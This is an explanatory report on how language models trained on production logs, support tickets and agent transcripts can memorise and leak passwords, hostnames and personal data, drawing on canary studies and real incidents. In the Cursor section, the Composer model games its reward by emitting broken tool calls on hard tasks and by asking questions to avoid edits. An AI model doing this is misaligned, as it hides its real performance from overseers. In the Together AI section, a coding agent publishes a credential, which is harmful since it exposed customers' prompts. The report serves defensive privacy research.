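# Training language models on production logs, tickets and transcripts: memorisation and leakage of sensitive content

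## What is in logs, tickets and transcripts, and what happens when a model is trained on them?

Operational data consists of the records that computer systems, and the people who use and repair them, produce in ordinary work. Servers write logs, customers and staff open tickets when something breaks, engineers write incident reports afterwards, and AI assistants save transcripts of their conversations. Companies have long kept these records to find faults. Some now also use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they contain information that a general-purpose model lacks about how a particular system fails and what people did about it.

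The records also contain passwords, the names of internal machines and details about customers. A language model can memorise parts of its training text and reproduce them months later for someone who should not see them.

The sensitive content falls into three categories. A secret is a string that grants access, such as a password, an API key (a code that one program uses to identify itself to another), a token or a private key. Infrastructure details are facts about internal systems, such as hostnames (the names of machines on a network), IP addresses, file paths, software versions and configuration values. Personal data is information about an identifiable person. A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, but renaming its servers takes much more work, and it cannot change a customer's medical history.

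### Logs

A program writes a line to its log whenever it reaches a logging statement that a developer placed in the code. *SDLog* (Aghili, Wu and colleagues, 2025) breaks a typical line into four parts: the time, a severity level, the name of the function that produced the line, and a free-form message. The message is the risky part, because a developer can insert any value that the program holds at that moment. Large systems can produce 120 to 200 million lines an hour.

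In *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs*, Aghili, Li and Khomh (2025) examined what those values usually are in 25 public log datasets from supercomputers, phones, web servers and other systems. They sampled 2,000 lines from each dataset, used a parser to separate fixed wording from the parts that change, and listed what the changing parts contained. They also reviewed 58 research articles on log privacy and asked 45 industry professionals which log attributes they consider sensitive.

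| Attribute | Public log datasets that contain it | Experts who consider it sensitive | Articles that treat it as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | 80% | 86% | 59% |
| File path | 72% | 52% | 7% |
| Hostname | 44% | 59% | 5% |
| Configuration details | 36% | 18% | 9% |
| Port number | 36% | 34% | 21% |
| MAC address (a network card's identifier) | 8% | 82% | 9% |
| Username | 8% | 20% | 14% |

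Researchers have concentrated on IP addresses and mostly ignored file paths and hostnames, which more than half of the experts worry about. One hostname in the public logs shows that a machine is in Amazon's Beijing data centres. Few of the experts worry about configuration details, which seems to underestimate the risk. Aghili and colleagues themselves count such details as sensitive, and some of the logs list the processor model, Linux version and compiler version, which would help someone plan an attack.

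The absence of passwords and keys from the table is only weak evidence that logs don't contain them. The survey's answer options were adapted, with small changes, from the attributes in the public datasets, which consist of logs that their owners were willing to publish, in several cases after editing.

Logging code provides better evidence on secrets. *Towards Secure Logging* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 101 reports of security faults in logging code from the issue trackers of 63 open-source projects, and sorted the faults into four categories and ten patterns.

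| Category (reports) | Patterns (reports) |
|---|---|
| Improper redaction or masking (43) | No masking (36); masking that fails (7) |
| Sensitive information exposure (38) | Credentials (20); users' private data (11); configuration data (7) |
| Insecure storage and access control (13) | Badly chosen logging level (10); log injection, in which an attacker forges entries (2); publicly accessible logs (1) |
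| Error and exception message exposure (7) | Exception messages (5); stack traces (2) |

Small coding mistakes can put secrets in logs. Apache Samza, a data-processing system, had a function that turned the whole configuration into text for printing, so passwords, API keys and database addresses went into the log. Apache Kafka, which passes messages between programs, masked passwords except in warnings about unrecognised settings, so if an administrator misspelled the name of a password setting, the password appeared in the log. Apache Hive, a database tool, removed confidential parts from queries only after it had logged the raw query. Apache Zeppelin's debug output, the extra detail that developers switch on while looking for a fault, included an encrypted user key together with a value that helps to decrypt it.

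Sensitive information also enters logs through errors. When a program fails, it often prints a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress at that moment. The trace gives class names and line numbers, which an attacker can use to map the system. The trace itself may contain no secrets, but developers sometimes put raw data in the accompanying error message, as Hive's developers did with the row being processed.

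Yuan and colleagues selected reports with a clear description and a known solution. Their counts therefore cover faults that somebody noticed and explained, and don't measure how often production logs contain passwords.

### Tickets and incident reports

People paste sensitive material into tickets themselves. Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, searched public fault reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code, for words such as "token" and "api key". The reports were full of copied logs, stack traces and shell commands. The researchers read the context of 54,148 suspicious strings and confirmed that 5,881 were secrets. This proportion is weak evidence about tickets in general, because the search terms favoured reports about keys and tokens. The team also asked 50 practitioners why people include secrets in reports.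 The most common explanation was that people don't know what counts as a secret, followed by time pressure.

Private support tickets are harder to study, but a theft in August 2025 led Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, to search its own. Thieves had copied the text of its support cases, and Cloudflare (2025) found 104 of its own API tokens in that text, although it does not ask customers to share credentials there. Cloudflare was searching for its own secrets, so the text may well have also contained passwords to customers' other systems. Incident reports include the same pasted logs and commands, and usually an account of which machine failed and why.

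The following ticket is invented, and will serve as the example from here on.

```
TICKET 20417
Invoicing has been unable to reach its database since 06:10.
Connecting by hand fails as well. I ran:

  psql "host=db-inv-03.corp.example user=svc_invoice password=plover-Tarn-4871"

and the service log shows:

  SQLException: connection attempt timed out
    at example.db.Pool.open(Pool.java:212)
    at example.db.Pool.borrow(Pool.java:148)
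    at example.jobs.Runner.start(Runner.java:57)
```

The engineer pasted the whole command because that was the quickest way to show what she had tried. Her password appears only in this ticket. The hostname appears in a few dozen other tickets. The stack trace, which comes from code that most of the company's services share, appears in several hundred others.

### Transcripts of chats and agents

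People often share personal data with chatbots. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, a 2026 study of participants' own ChatGPT histories, 35% of conversations and 22% of turns contained some personal data, as did more than half of conversations about mental health. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports a higher rate per message, flagging 428,865 of 1,242,109 user messages, or about 35%. Its twenty categories of disclosure include location, job and wealth, which may explain part of the difference. Transcripts can also contain secrets, such as when a customer tells a support chatbot which password the login page keeps rejecting. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) notes that developers share source code containing confidential information when they want help with an error.

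An agent's transcript can contain a secret even if nobody types it. An agent is a model that runs commands and reads files by itself to finish a task, and its transcript includes the output of every command because the model needs that output to choose the next step. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a session in which a debugging command printed the full command line of a running experiment, including a key for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The key entered the transcript, went to the company that ran the model, and stayed in the conversation through later turns.

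Old logging habits make this worse. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, and traced 73.5% of the credential-leak vulnerabilities to debug logging. Agent software feeds whatever a program prints into the model's input, so debug output that used to just appear on a developer's screen now becomes part of a transcript.

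*Soei* (2026) covers 45 sessions of real work with a coding agent on one developer's workstation, between April and October 2026. Of 102,233 records, 1,326 contained strings that looked like credentials, spread over 16 sessions. Only 44 of these records were the developer's own prompts, while 654 were messages from the agent and 628 were arguments it passed to its tools. The data come from one person's machine, and pattern matching produces false positives. However, 208 of the matches were almost certainly real tokens, and they contained only five distinct tokens between them. An agent that has read a key once keeps repeating it, and repetition is among the strongest influences on what a model memorises, according to the review of earlier work in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026).

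### From record to trained model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During training, a program feeds the model real text and computes a penalty, the loss, for each position:

loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

The loss is 6.9 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.001, and 0.1 if it gave a probability of 0.9. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text.

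This formula applies to a password in the same way as to the word "database". Suppose the password in ticket 20417 is six tokens long. The probability that the model produces it is the product of the six token probabilities, so if each is 0.001, the chance is one in 10¹⁸. If training raises each to 0.9, anyone who can supply the preceding text has a 53% chance of getting the password.

Most companies that train a model on their own records fine-tune an existing one, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as routine for data that "cannot leave the building", such as support tickets, patient records and hiring files. *OpsLLM* (2026) is an example from software operations. Its developers selected good material from a large collection of operational data with human help, fine-tuned a model on it, and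 then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to improve its diagnosis of faults.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of weights trained during fine-tuning. It keeps the original weights fixed and, for a large matrix of them, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. Anything the model learns from the tickets is stored in the added weights. A company that still has these in a separate file can remove them and recover the original model. After ordinary fine-tuning, this is possible only if someone kept a copy of the original.

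Which tokens count towards the loss also matters. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained some of their models on student essays with every token as a target, including names and phone numbers. In other tests, the model received a document and a question, and the loss covered only the answer. A company could likewise give the model ticket 20417 as input and compute the loss only on the engineer's fix. The model would then not be trained directly to predict the password, unless the fix repeats it.

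Users' ratings can also become training material. Usually, people rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and then they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Developers can also train directly on well-rated conversations. Mireshghallah and Li, in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, point out that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer can make the entire conversation available for training.

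Training the next version of a model on operational data, including the model's own past outputs, creates a feedback loop. Recommendation systems have worked this way for years. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes production systems that log users' interactions, compute metrics and trigger model updates. Coding agents offer richer material. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real coding-agent sessions, in which users objected to the agent's output in nearly every other turn, and proposes using these sessions to train simulated users.

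Retrieval avoids training on the records. The company keeps its tickets in a searchable store, and software adds the ones most similar to a user's question to the prompt, the text given to the model before it answers. RCACopilot, a diagnostic system covered in the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), summarises a new incident, fetches similar past incidents, and has the model choose the one most likely to share the same cause. According to the survey, researchers working on this kind of diagnosis have made little use of fine-tuning. Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the software can no longer fetch a ticket once someone deletes it from the store. Until then, the model may still receive the ticket and repeat any password in it to whoever asked.

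### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a training example when it retains that particular example, beyond the general pattern the example belongs to. A model trained on the company's tickets will complete the stack trace in ticket 20417 perfectly, but that does not show it memorised the ticket, because a model trained on every ticket except this one would do the same.

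Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measure this by splitting a dataset at random into two halves and training one model on each, using the same recipe. For each token, they subtract the log-probability under the model that did not see the record from the log-probability under the model that did. If both models give a token of the stack trace a probability of 0.95, the difference is zero. If the model that saw the record gives a token of the password 0.9 and the other gives it 0.001, the difference is 6.8. Patterns that both halves support cancel out. The method assumes that each sensitive item appears in only one half. A key that an agent has repeated across many sessions would end up in both halves and could also cancel out, even though both models had memorised it.

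Extraction is the recovery of memorised content from a model's outputs, and not everything memorised is recoverable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measure the probability a model assigns to passages known to be absent from its training data, and use this to set a threshold that a training passage must exceed to count as memorised. For 50-token passages from books and Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold was in some cases as low as 10⁻²⁷. A passage slightly above that threshold counts as memorised, but nobody could sample enough outputs to see it appear.

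The baseline also helps testers avoid mistaking copying or guessing for memorisation. A capable model told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. A model can also complete short passages correctly because they are easy to guess. OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as endings from its training data. A random password is better evidence of memorisation than ten tokens of encyclopaedia prose because it is so hard to guess, but a predictable password such as "admin123" is not. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) recommends that tests with canaries, which are artificial secrets planted in the data, distinguish recall of stored content from copying the prompt or following a cue.

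Attacks differ in how much of the training text the attacker must already know. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) explains two terms from earlier research. Memorisation is "discoverable" if the model, given the beginning of a training passage, continues it word for word when it always picks the most probable next token. It is "extractable" if any prompt makes the model output the passage. A former employee who remembers how ticket 20417 began could try the first method, but a stranger would need to find a prompt that works without that knowledge. Testing only with the most probable token understates the risk, because repeated random sampling sometimes recovers a passage that this method misses.

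In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to judge whether it was in the training data. Someone with a copy of ticket 20417 learns that the company trained on it but gets no new password. Revealing membership can itself be harmful when the data is personal, for example if the dataset consists of complaints to a clinic. Attackers also use membership inference in extraction. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which they generate a large amount of text from the model, then use membership inference to discard whatever the model probably did not memorise. If extraction fails, the record may still have been in the training data, and the model may still have memorised it, as Cooper and colleagues stress.

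### Three paths out

The password in ticket 20417 can reach an outsider through the model's weights, the stored training dataset, or the companies that handle prompts and logs.

The first path requires memorisation. Anyone who can query the model could receive the memorised text, and anyone who copies the weights also copies that text. Deleting the original ticket does not remove its text from the trained weights. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* recounts that the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda was accused of revealing addresses and bank accounts from the messages used to train it.

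The second path does not involve the model. To train on its tickets, a company has to gather them in one place, clean them and give engineers or contractors access, which creates another copy of everything in them. In the Cloudflare theft, the intruder copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, using credentials stolen from the maker of a chatbot connected to the support system. These were live support records, not a training set, but a training set built from them would have held the same text in a second location, including the password with the matching hostname and username beside it.

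The third path starts when someone uses a model that another company runs. An agent working on ticket 20417 sends the ticket to that company in its prompt, and sends it again with each later turn. According to Xia and Park, providers may retain, log or cache this text even when they do not train on it, and in 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes how text can also reach third-party trackers, because a chat platform turns the user's question into a title and displays it in the web page.

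Mireshghallah and Li think AI privacy researchers have the wrong priorities. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either the memorisation of training data or cryptographic protection for chats. They consider other harms more pressing. This is a reasonable view for a password in a ticket, since someone who steals the stored text needs neither luck nor clever prompting. But a company can restrict access to a dataset, delete it or switch providers, while it cannot inspect a model's weights to find out whether they contain the password.

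The paths are also hard to tell apart from the output alone. If an assistant prints the password from ticket 20417, the model may have memorised it in training, or a retrieval system may have added the ticket to the prompt. An investigator has to check the prompt before attributing the leak to training.

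## Who trains models on this data, and what has leaked so far?

Microsoft was among the first companies to publish results from training language models on its own operational data. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), Toufique Ahmed and colleagues used more than 40,000 incidents from over 1,000 of Microsoft's cloud services. They fine-tuned several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to read an incident's title and summary and write its likely cause or the steps that would fix it. They compared the answers with what engineers had recorded after solving the problem. Fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's average score by 45.5% for causes and 131.3% for fixes, compared with the same model without fine-tuning. These scores measure similarity of wording, so a model can score higher by writing like Microsoft's engineers as well as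 by being right. The engineers also seem to have found the advice fairly useful, as over 70% of those who rated it gave it at least three out of five.

The study measured usefulness and did not test for leaks. A leak would probably have done limited harm, because the users of such a tool mostly work for the company whose secrets it might reveal, although few of them should have every team's passwords. The researchers also expected the models to need frequent retraining on the latest incidents. Once engineers write their incident reports with the model's help, this retraining will include text the model helped write.

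A leak can reach many more people when a software vendor trains a model on its customers' records, because one customer could receive another's password. Atlassian, GitHub and Cursor have each described how they use such records.

### Atlassian

Atlassian sells Jira for tracking tasks and software bugs, Jira Service Management for handling support requests, and Confluence for storing internal documents. It used to analyse a customer's content only to improve that customer's own service. According to Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs*, from 17 August 2026 it uses the content to improve its products for all customers.

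Atlassian distinguishes in-app data from metadata. In-app data is what people type, such as the title, description and comments of a Jira item, the text of a Confluence page, and the names of custom emoji. Metadata is what Atlassian derives from this content and from people's use of the products. Some of it is numerical, such as a page's complexity score. The rest is "common patterns", which are phrases and topics that recur across many customers' searches, settings and conversations with Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. One of the company's examples is "vacation policy".

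| Highest active plan in the organisation | Metadata | In-app data |
|---|---|---|
| Free | On, no opt-out | On by default |
| Standard | On, no opt-out | On by default |
| Premium | On, no opt-out | Off by default |
| Enterprise | On by default | Off by default |

An administrator can change the in-app setting on any plan, but only Enterprise customers can refuse to share metadata. An organisation's highest plan sets its defaults, even if that plan is a trial. According to Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI*, administrators received the settings between 16 April and 19 May 2026, which left 90 days to review them. Atlassian excludes government bodies, organisations that handle health records under the US law HIPAA, and some financial firms, but it includes schools and universities, even government-run ones. It also excludes products without a setting yet, such as Bitbucket,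 where companies store code.

Atlassian justifies the change by saying that richer and more varied data will improve its AI features. For example, it may train its search models on common queries, or sort Jira items by purpose to build better templates. Rovo might also offer to create a work item instead of asking whether the user needs help. None of these examples obviously requires a model to learn the wording of tickets, but Atlassian does not rule that out.

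Atlassian de-identifies and aggregates the data before using it for other customers. De-identification removes information that directly identifies people, such as names and email addresses. It would do little to protect ticket 20417, because neither the password nor the hostname identifies a person. Atlassian also omits rare phrases that may be unique to one organisation when it extracts common phrases. This would help more, because it would exclude both the password and the hostname. A name that appears in dozens of one company's tickets is still rare across customers.

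However, Atlassian describes this as a rule for extracting phrases, not for every use of in-app data. The FAQs do not make clear what "aggregated" means for the other uses. The password disappears if the company keeps only totals, such as how often a certain kind of ticket leads to a restart, but it remains if the company pools the de-identified text of many customers' tickets.

When a customer opts out or deletes a site, Atlassian promises to remove in-app data from its shared datasets within 30 days and metadata within 90, and to retrain any models it trained on the data. Retraining matters most for memorisation, but Atlassian gives no deadline for it, so the old model could remain in use after the data has been removed.

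Also, only the customer's administrator can make this choice. The engineer who wrote ticket 20417 has no setting of her own, and neither does a client whose details someone pastes into a comment.

### GitHub

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has trained its models on users' interactions with Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. This data includes users' questions, the suggestions they accept or change, the code around their cursor, their comments and documentation, file names, repository structure, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The policy covers individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+). GitHub excludes Business and Enterprise plans, as well as repositories that belong to enterprises, and it kept earlier opt-outs in force.

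GitHub does not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files, and says it chose that phrase deliberately. But when someone uses Copilot in a private repository, Copilot has to process some of the code, and GitHub may train on what it processes. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) makes the same distinction.

A programmer might open a configuration file that contains an API key and ask Copilot why a connection keeps failing. GitHub would not take the key from the stored file, but Copilot could read it in the code around the cursor. The "at rest" rule works well for files that nobody has open, but less well for secrets, because people tend to open the files that contain them when something has broken and they want help.

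GitHub justifies the change by citing a trial with Microsoft employees. Its first models learned from public data and hand-written code samples. Adding the employees' interaction data increased the share of suggestions that programmers accepted in several languages, although GitHub gives no figures. It expects data from a more varied group of users to bring wider gains, and it describes the change as established industry practice. It may share the data with Microsoft and other affiliates, but not with outside AI companies.

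Individual users decide whether to opt out, but the code is often not theirs. An employee with a personal subscription could send an employer's code into the training data without anyone else knowing. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* addresses this. Staff and students must use university-managed licences when they use Copilot on the university's code. They may use a personal plan only if they have turned off training and obtained written approval in advance. GitHub excludes enterprise repositories from training, which removes part of the problem but does not help a small firm whose contractor keeps the code in a personal account.

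### Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has the fastest feedback loop of the three. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. The system collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and turns users' responses into rewards. It adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, then tests the new checkpoint. Cursor releases the new checkpoint if it is not noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in one day.

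Cursor trains on real sessions because simulated environments, where developers usually train coding agents, can imitate a computer well but not the person giving instructions. Speed matters because the method works best on data from the same version of the model that is being updated. In a comparison on live users, the new training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but a company with heavy traffic can make them repeatedly.

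Jackson and colleagues write about the quality of the model and do not discuss secrets in users' sessions. The risk differs somewhat from that in ordinary fine-tuning, because this kind of reinforcement learning changes the probability of what the model itself wrote. A key that merely sits in a user's file is therefore not a direct target. But agents tend to repeat keys they have read, as the sessions in *Soei* showed. If Composer copied a key into a command and the user was happy with the result, the update could make the whole command more likely, including the key. One key among billions of tokens may have too little effect to matter, and Cursor has not reported a measurement of this effect.

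The existing checks on Composer would probably not catch a memorised key. Jackson and colleagues describe two ways in which the model exploited its rewards. The system originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. The developers noticed the second behaviour when monitoring showed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits. A memorised key would not change the number of edits or lower the model's score on a coding test.

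Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A leak from such a model might reach only that organisation's staff, as at Microsoft, but the training data would contain the same hostnames and keys much more often.

### Leaks from stored data

A company can expose training data without training anything on it. In April 2026, Meta began using a tool called the Model Capability Initiative to record its US employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, in order to teach its models how people use computers. According to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026), the company paused the program on 22 June, after documents seen by Reuters showed that all of Meta's staff could open sensitive employee data. This reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions.

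This leak came from the stored data, through a mistake in access permissions, and involved no outside attacker. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the material, but that does not establish that nobody looked. Keystroke records are unusually risky training data because they contain the passwords people type, unless the software filters them out.

Employees had already objected to the monitoring, and Meta had responded by letting them pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time. The Next Web also expects a conflict with the GDPR, the European data protection law, under which employees' consent is suspect because employers have power over them. It is unclear how far that law applies to a programme that recorded employees in the United States, though their conversations and screens may well have included colleagues in Europe.

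Together AI, which runs open models for other companies, notified customers in *Security event* (2026) of an incident that involved some of the prompts they had submitted in June and July. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, the company had sampled the prompts for software testing and put them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. One of its AI coding agents then included a credential for that repository in code that it published on GitHub, and an intruder used the credential to download the samples.

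In this case an AI system did publish a secret, but that is not evidence that its model had memorised it. Coding agents can read credentials from the files and settings they work with, which is a simpler explanation. Together AI had collected the prompts for testing, but a training set behind the same credential would have been just as easy to download.

### Leaks from companies that run models

The samples stolen from Together AI included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. These probably came from Dragos, an industrial security company that was testing AI providers at the time. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the study, in which Dragos sent about two million prompts containing canaries to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The canaries were unique web links and working keys for empty accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service.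 If anyone used a key, Dragos could work out which prompt it came from.

At least three providers had intruders in their systems, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that in the largest, someone stole every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The thief tested some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to create new users to keep access. Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026) reports that the stolen keys turned up in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Real customers' prompts went through the same systems, so Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied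 those too.

The intruder must have copied the traffic as it arrived, because some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model processed them. The keys therefore cannot have come from the model's weights.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Dragos found an online marketplace that sends each request to whichever seller offers the lowest price. Some sellers turned on request logging and collected what customers sent. According to The Hacker News, someone using a Mac on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts, typed login attempts by hand, and later tried several of the AWS keys. Dragos had sent one of those keys to a different routing service, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace.

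Many customers try to protect themselves with Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider should not store a prompt after processing it. Some of the stolen requests had this setting. Moore said that such a setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

Providers did not always respect the setting either. One Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection. The lab also opened links from prompts that Dragos sent to its models through US hosting companies, so text from those prompts was reaching the lab too.

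Some of this may have an innocent explanation. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises a notice that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, published on 24 November. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. It has since deleted the recorded links and disabled the mechanism on the routes where it confirmed the problem. Apart from the opening of the links, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

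Someone posted a link from a test prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy. An automatic scanner could open many links without anyone reading the prompts, but it would not account for this case. The Hacker News does not name the provider.

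Canaries can show that someone kept or used a prompt, but often not why. A provider might store prompts to investigate abuse, fix faults or train its next model. Dragos's study is strong evidence that prompts leak from the companies that handle them, but it does not show how many of those prompts become training data.

*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes how OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, responded to the study. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, which are access points for particular models. Some of these removals were precautionary. It found no breach of its own systems, and it is adapting Dragos's method to keep checking its providers. In response to the study, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, also advised customers using three of those models to treat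 every secret they had sent as exposed and to revoke whatever had leaked.

People who use an application may not know which other companies handle their text. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a second breach at Fireworks AI exposed customer data and some conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking application.

### Lee Luda

The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released the chatbot Lee Luda in December 2020 with the personality of a 20-year-old student. The company took it offline in January 2021 after users complained that its replies sometimes contained strangers' names, addresses and bank details. These details could appear to have leaked from the model's weights. Scatter Lab had built the chatbot from private conversations on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. People had uploaded the conversations to two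 of the company's other apps, Text At and Science of Love, to have their relationships analysed.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then roughly 93,000 US dollars, on Scatter Lab on 28 April 2021. It found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to develop the chatbot's algorithms, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The apps' privacy policies had mentioned developing new services, but the Commission did not accept this as consent to build a chatbot.

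According to the decision, Scatter Lab had stored about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties in a database, and the chatbot's trained model selected one of them for each reply instead of writing a new one. So if a reply contained someone's name, a real person had once typed that sentence. Lee Luda therefore belongs with the leaks from stored data, even though the leaked text reached the public through a chatbot. Scatter Lab could have stopped a particular sentence from appearing again by deleting it from the database.

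The Commission also found that Scatter Lab had leaked data separately from the chatbot, by posting 1,431 of the messages on GitHub together with one of its models. These included 22 people's given names.

### Secrets from a company model's weights

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a company's model outputting a password, key or other operational secret memorised from the company's own records. Such a leak is possible, since researchers have recovered credentials from commercial coding assistants trained on public data that contained them.

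Such leaks may have happened rarely or never. Training on operational data at scale is fairly new, and the Atlassian and GitHub programmes date only from 2026. Many secrets occur only once or twice in the data. Companies also replace passwords, so any password a model reveals may no longer work.

But people could easily miss such a leak. Suppose a vendor trains an assistant on ticket 20417, and the assistant later gives a user at another company an example command that contains `plover-Tarn-4871`. The user would probably assume the password was made up, because she has no copy of the ticket and may not be able to reach the database to try it. The engineer who wrote the ticket would recognise the password, but she doesn't see the assistant's answer.

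If an attacker recognised the password and used it, the victim would struggle to find out how the attacker got it. Dragos could trace each key because it had put that key in only one prompt. A real password may be in a ticket, a log, a chat message and several people's notes, and most investigators would check those places before suspecting a language model.

Intruders took data from the breached providers for up to several months without the providers noticing, although security teams look for that kind of theft. When a model prints a memorised password, by contrast, nobody breaks in, and the only trace may be an ordinary question and answer in a log, which zero retention would remove. If the leak happens inside one company, the staff who discover it may change the password and tell nobody outside.

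Frequent retraining makes an investigation even harder. To confirm that the password came from the weights, an investigator would want to ask the same checkpoint the same question without the ticket in the prompt. A vendor that releases a new checkpoint every five hours may have replaced that one before anyone complains, and may not have kept a copy.

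## How does a model memorise a password, a hostname or an error message?

The evidence on how a model stores a password comes from experiments, because there is no documented leak to study. In most of them, researchers plant canaries in the training data and check whether the trained model can complete them.

### Why training stores a random string

A model's loss on a whole record is the sum of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to each actual token. *AI Safety* (Savine, 2024) points out that, in theory, the best way to minimise training loss is to memorise the next token after every passage in the training data. Very large datasets prevent most of this, and models trained on them predict new text almost as well as their training text. Fine-tuning probably offers less protection, because a company may train on only a few thousand tickets and go through them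 several times.

The last four characters of the password in ticket 20417 are 4871. Even if the model has learned everything general about the company's passwords, including that they end in four random digits, it can't do better than a probability of 1 in 10,000 for these digits, which gives a loss of 9.2. More tickets don't help, because no other ticket contains information about this number. If the model instead stores the digits together with the text before them, and gives each digit a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.4. Training lowers the loss where it can, and for these digits it can do so only by storing them.

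The training signal is also strongest for the tokens that the model predicts worst. A model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the actual token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The derivative therefore has a magnitude of 0.999 for a password token with a probability of 0.001, but only 0.05 for a stack-trace token with a probability of 0.95, about twenty times less. The update changes the weights that produced the prediction from the preceding text, so it associates the password with that text, here a command containing `db-inv-03` and `svc_invoice`. Each update is small, and later batches of text move the same weights in other directions, so one encounter is usually not enough for the model to memorise the password, but the effects of repeated encounters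 add up.

A model has to memorise less to reproduce the hostname `db-inv-03.corp.example` than to reproduce a password. Other tickets teach it that database names start with `db-` and end in `.corp.example`, and ticket 20417 begins with the word "Invoicing", which suggests `inv`, so only the `03` is uncertain. If the company has eight invoicing databases, the model can give the right number a probability of 1 in 8 without retaining anything from this ticket. A model that has learned the naming scheme can also produce the names of real machines that never appeared in its training data, and in this respect hostnames are easier to leak than passwords.

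To reproduce the error message, the model needs to store hardly anything specific to this ticket, because it learns the stack trace from all the other tickets that contain it. The trace can still reveal an internal class name such as `example.db.Pool` to an outsider who should not know it, so a leak does not always require memorisation in the strict sense.

### How many repetitions it takes

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang measured the effect of repetition. They made 800 canaries from email addresses and phone numbers and divided them into six groups, which appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times in the training data. They mixed the resulting 8,450 training examples with 75,000 ordinary ones. In each canary, the prompt was a text that broke off just before the address or number, and the answer contained the missing value. They kept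 another 1,000 canaries out of training for comparison.

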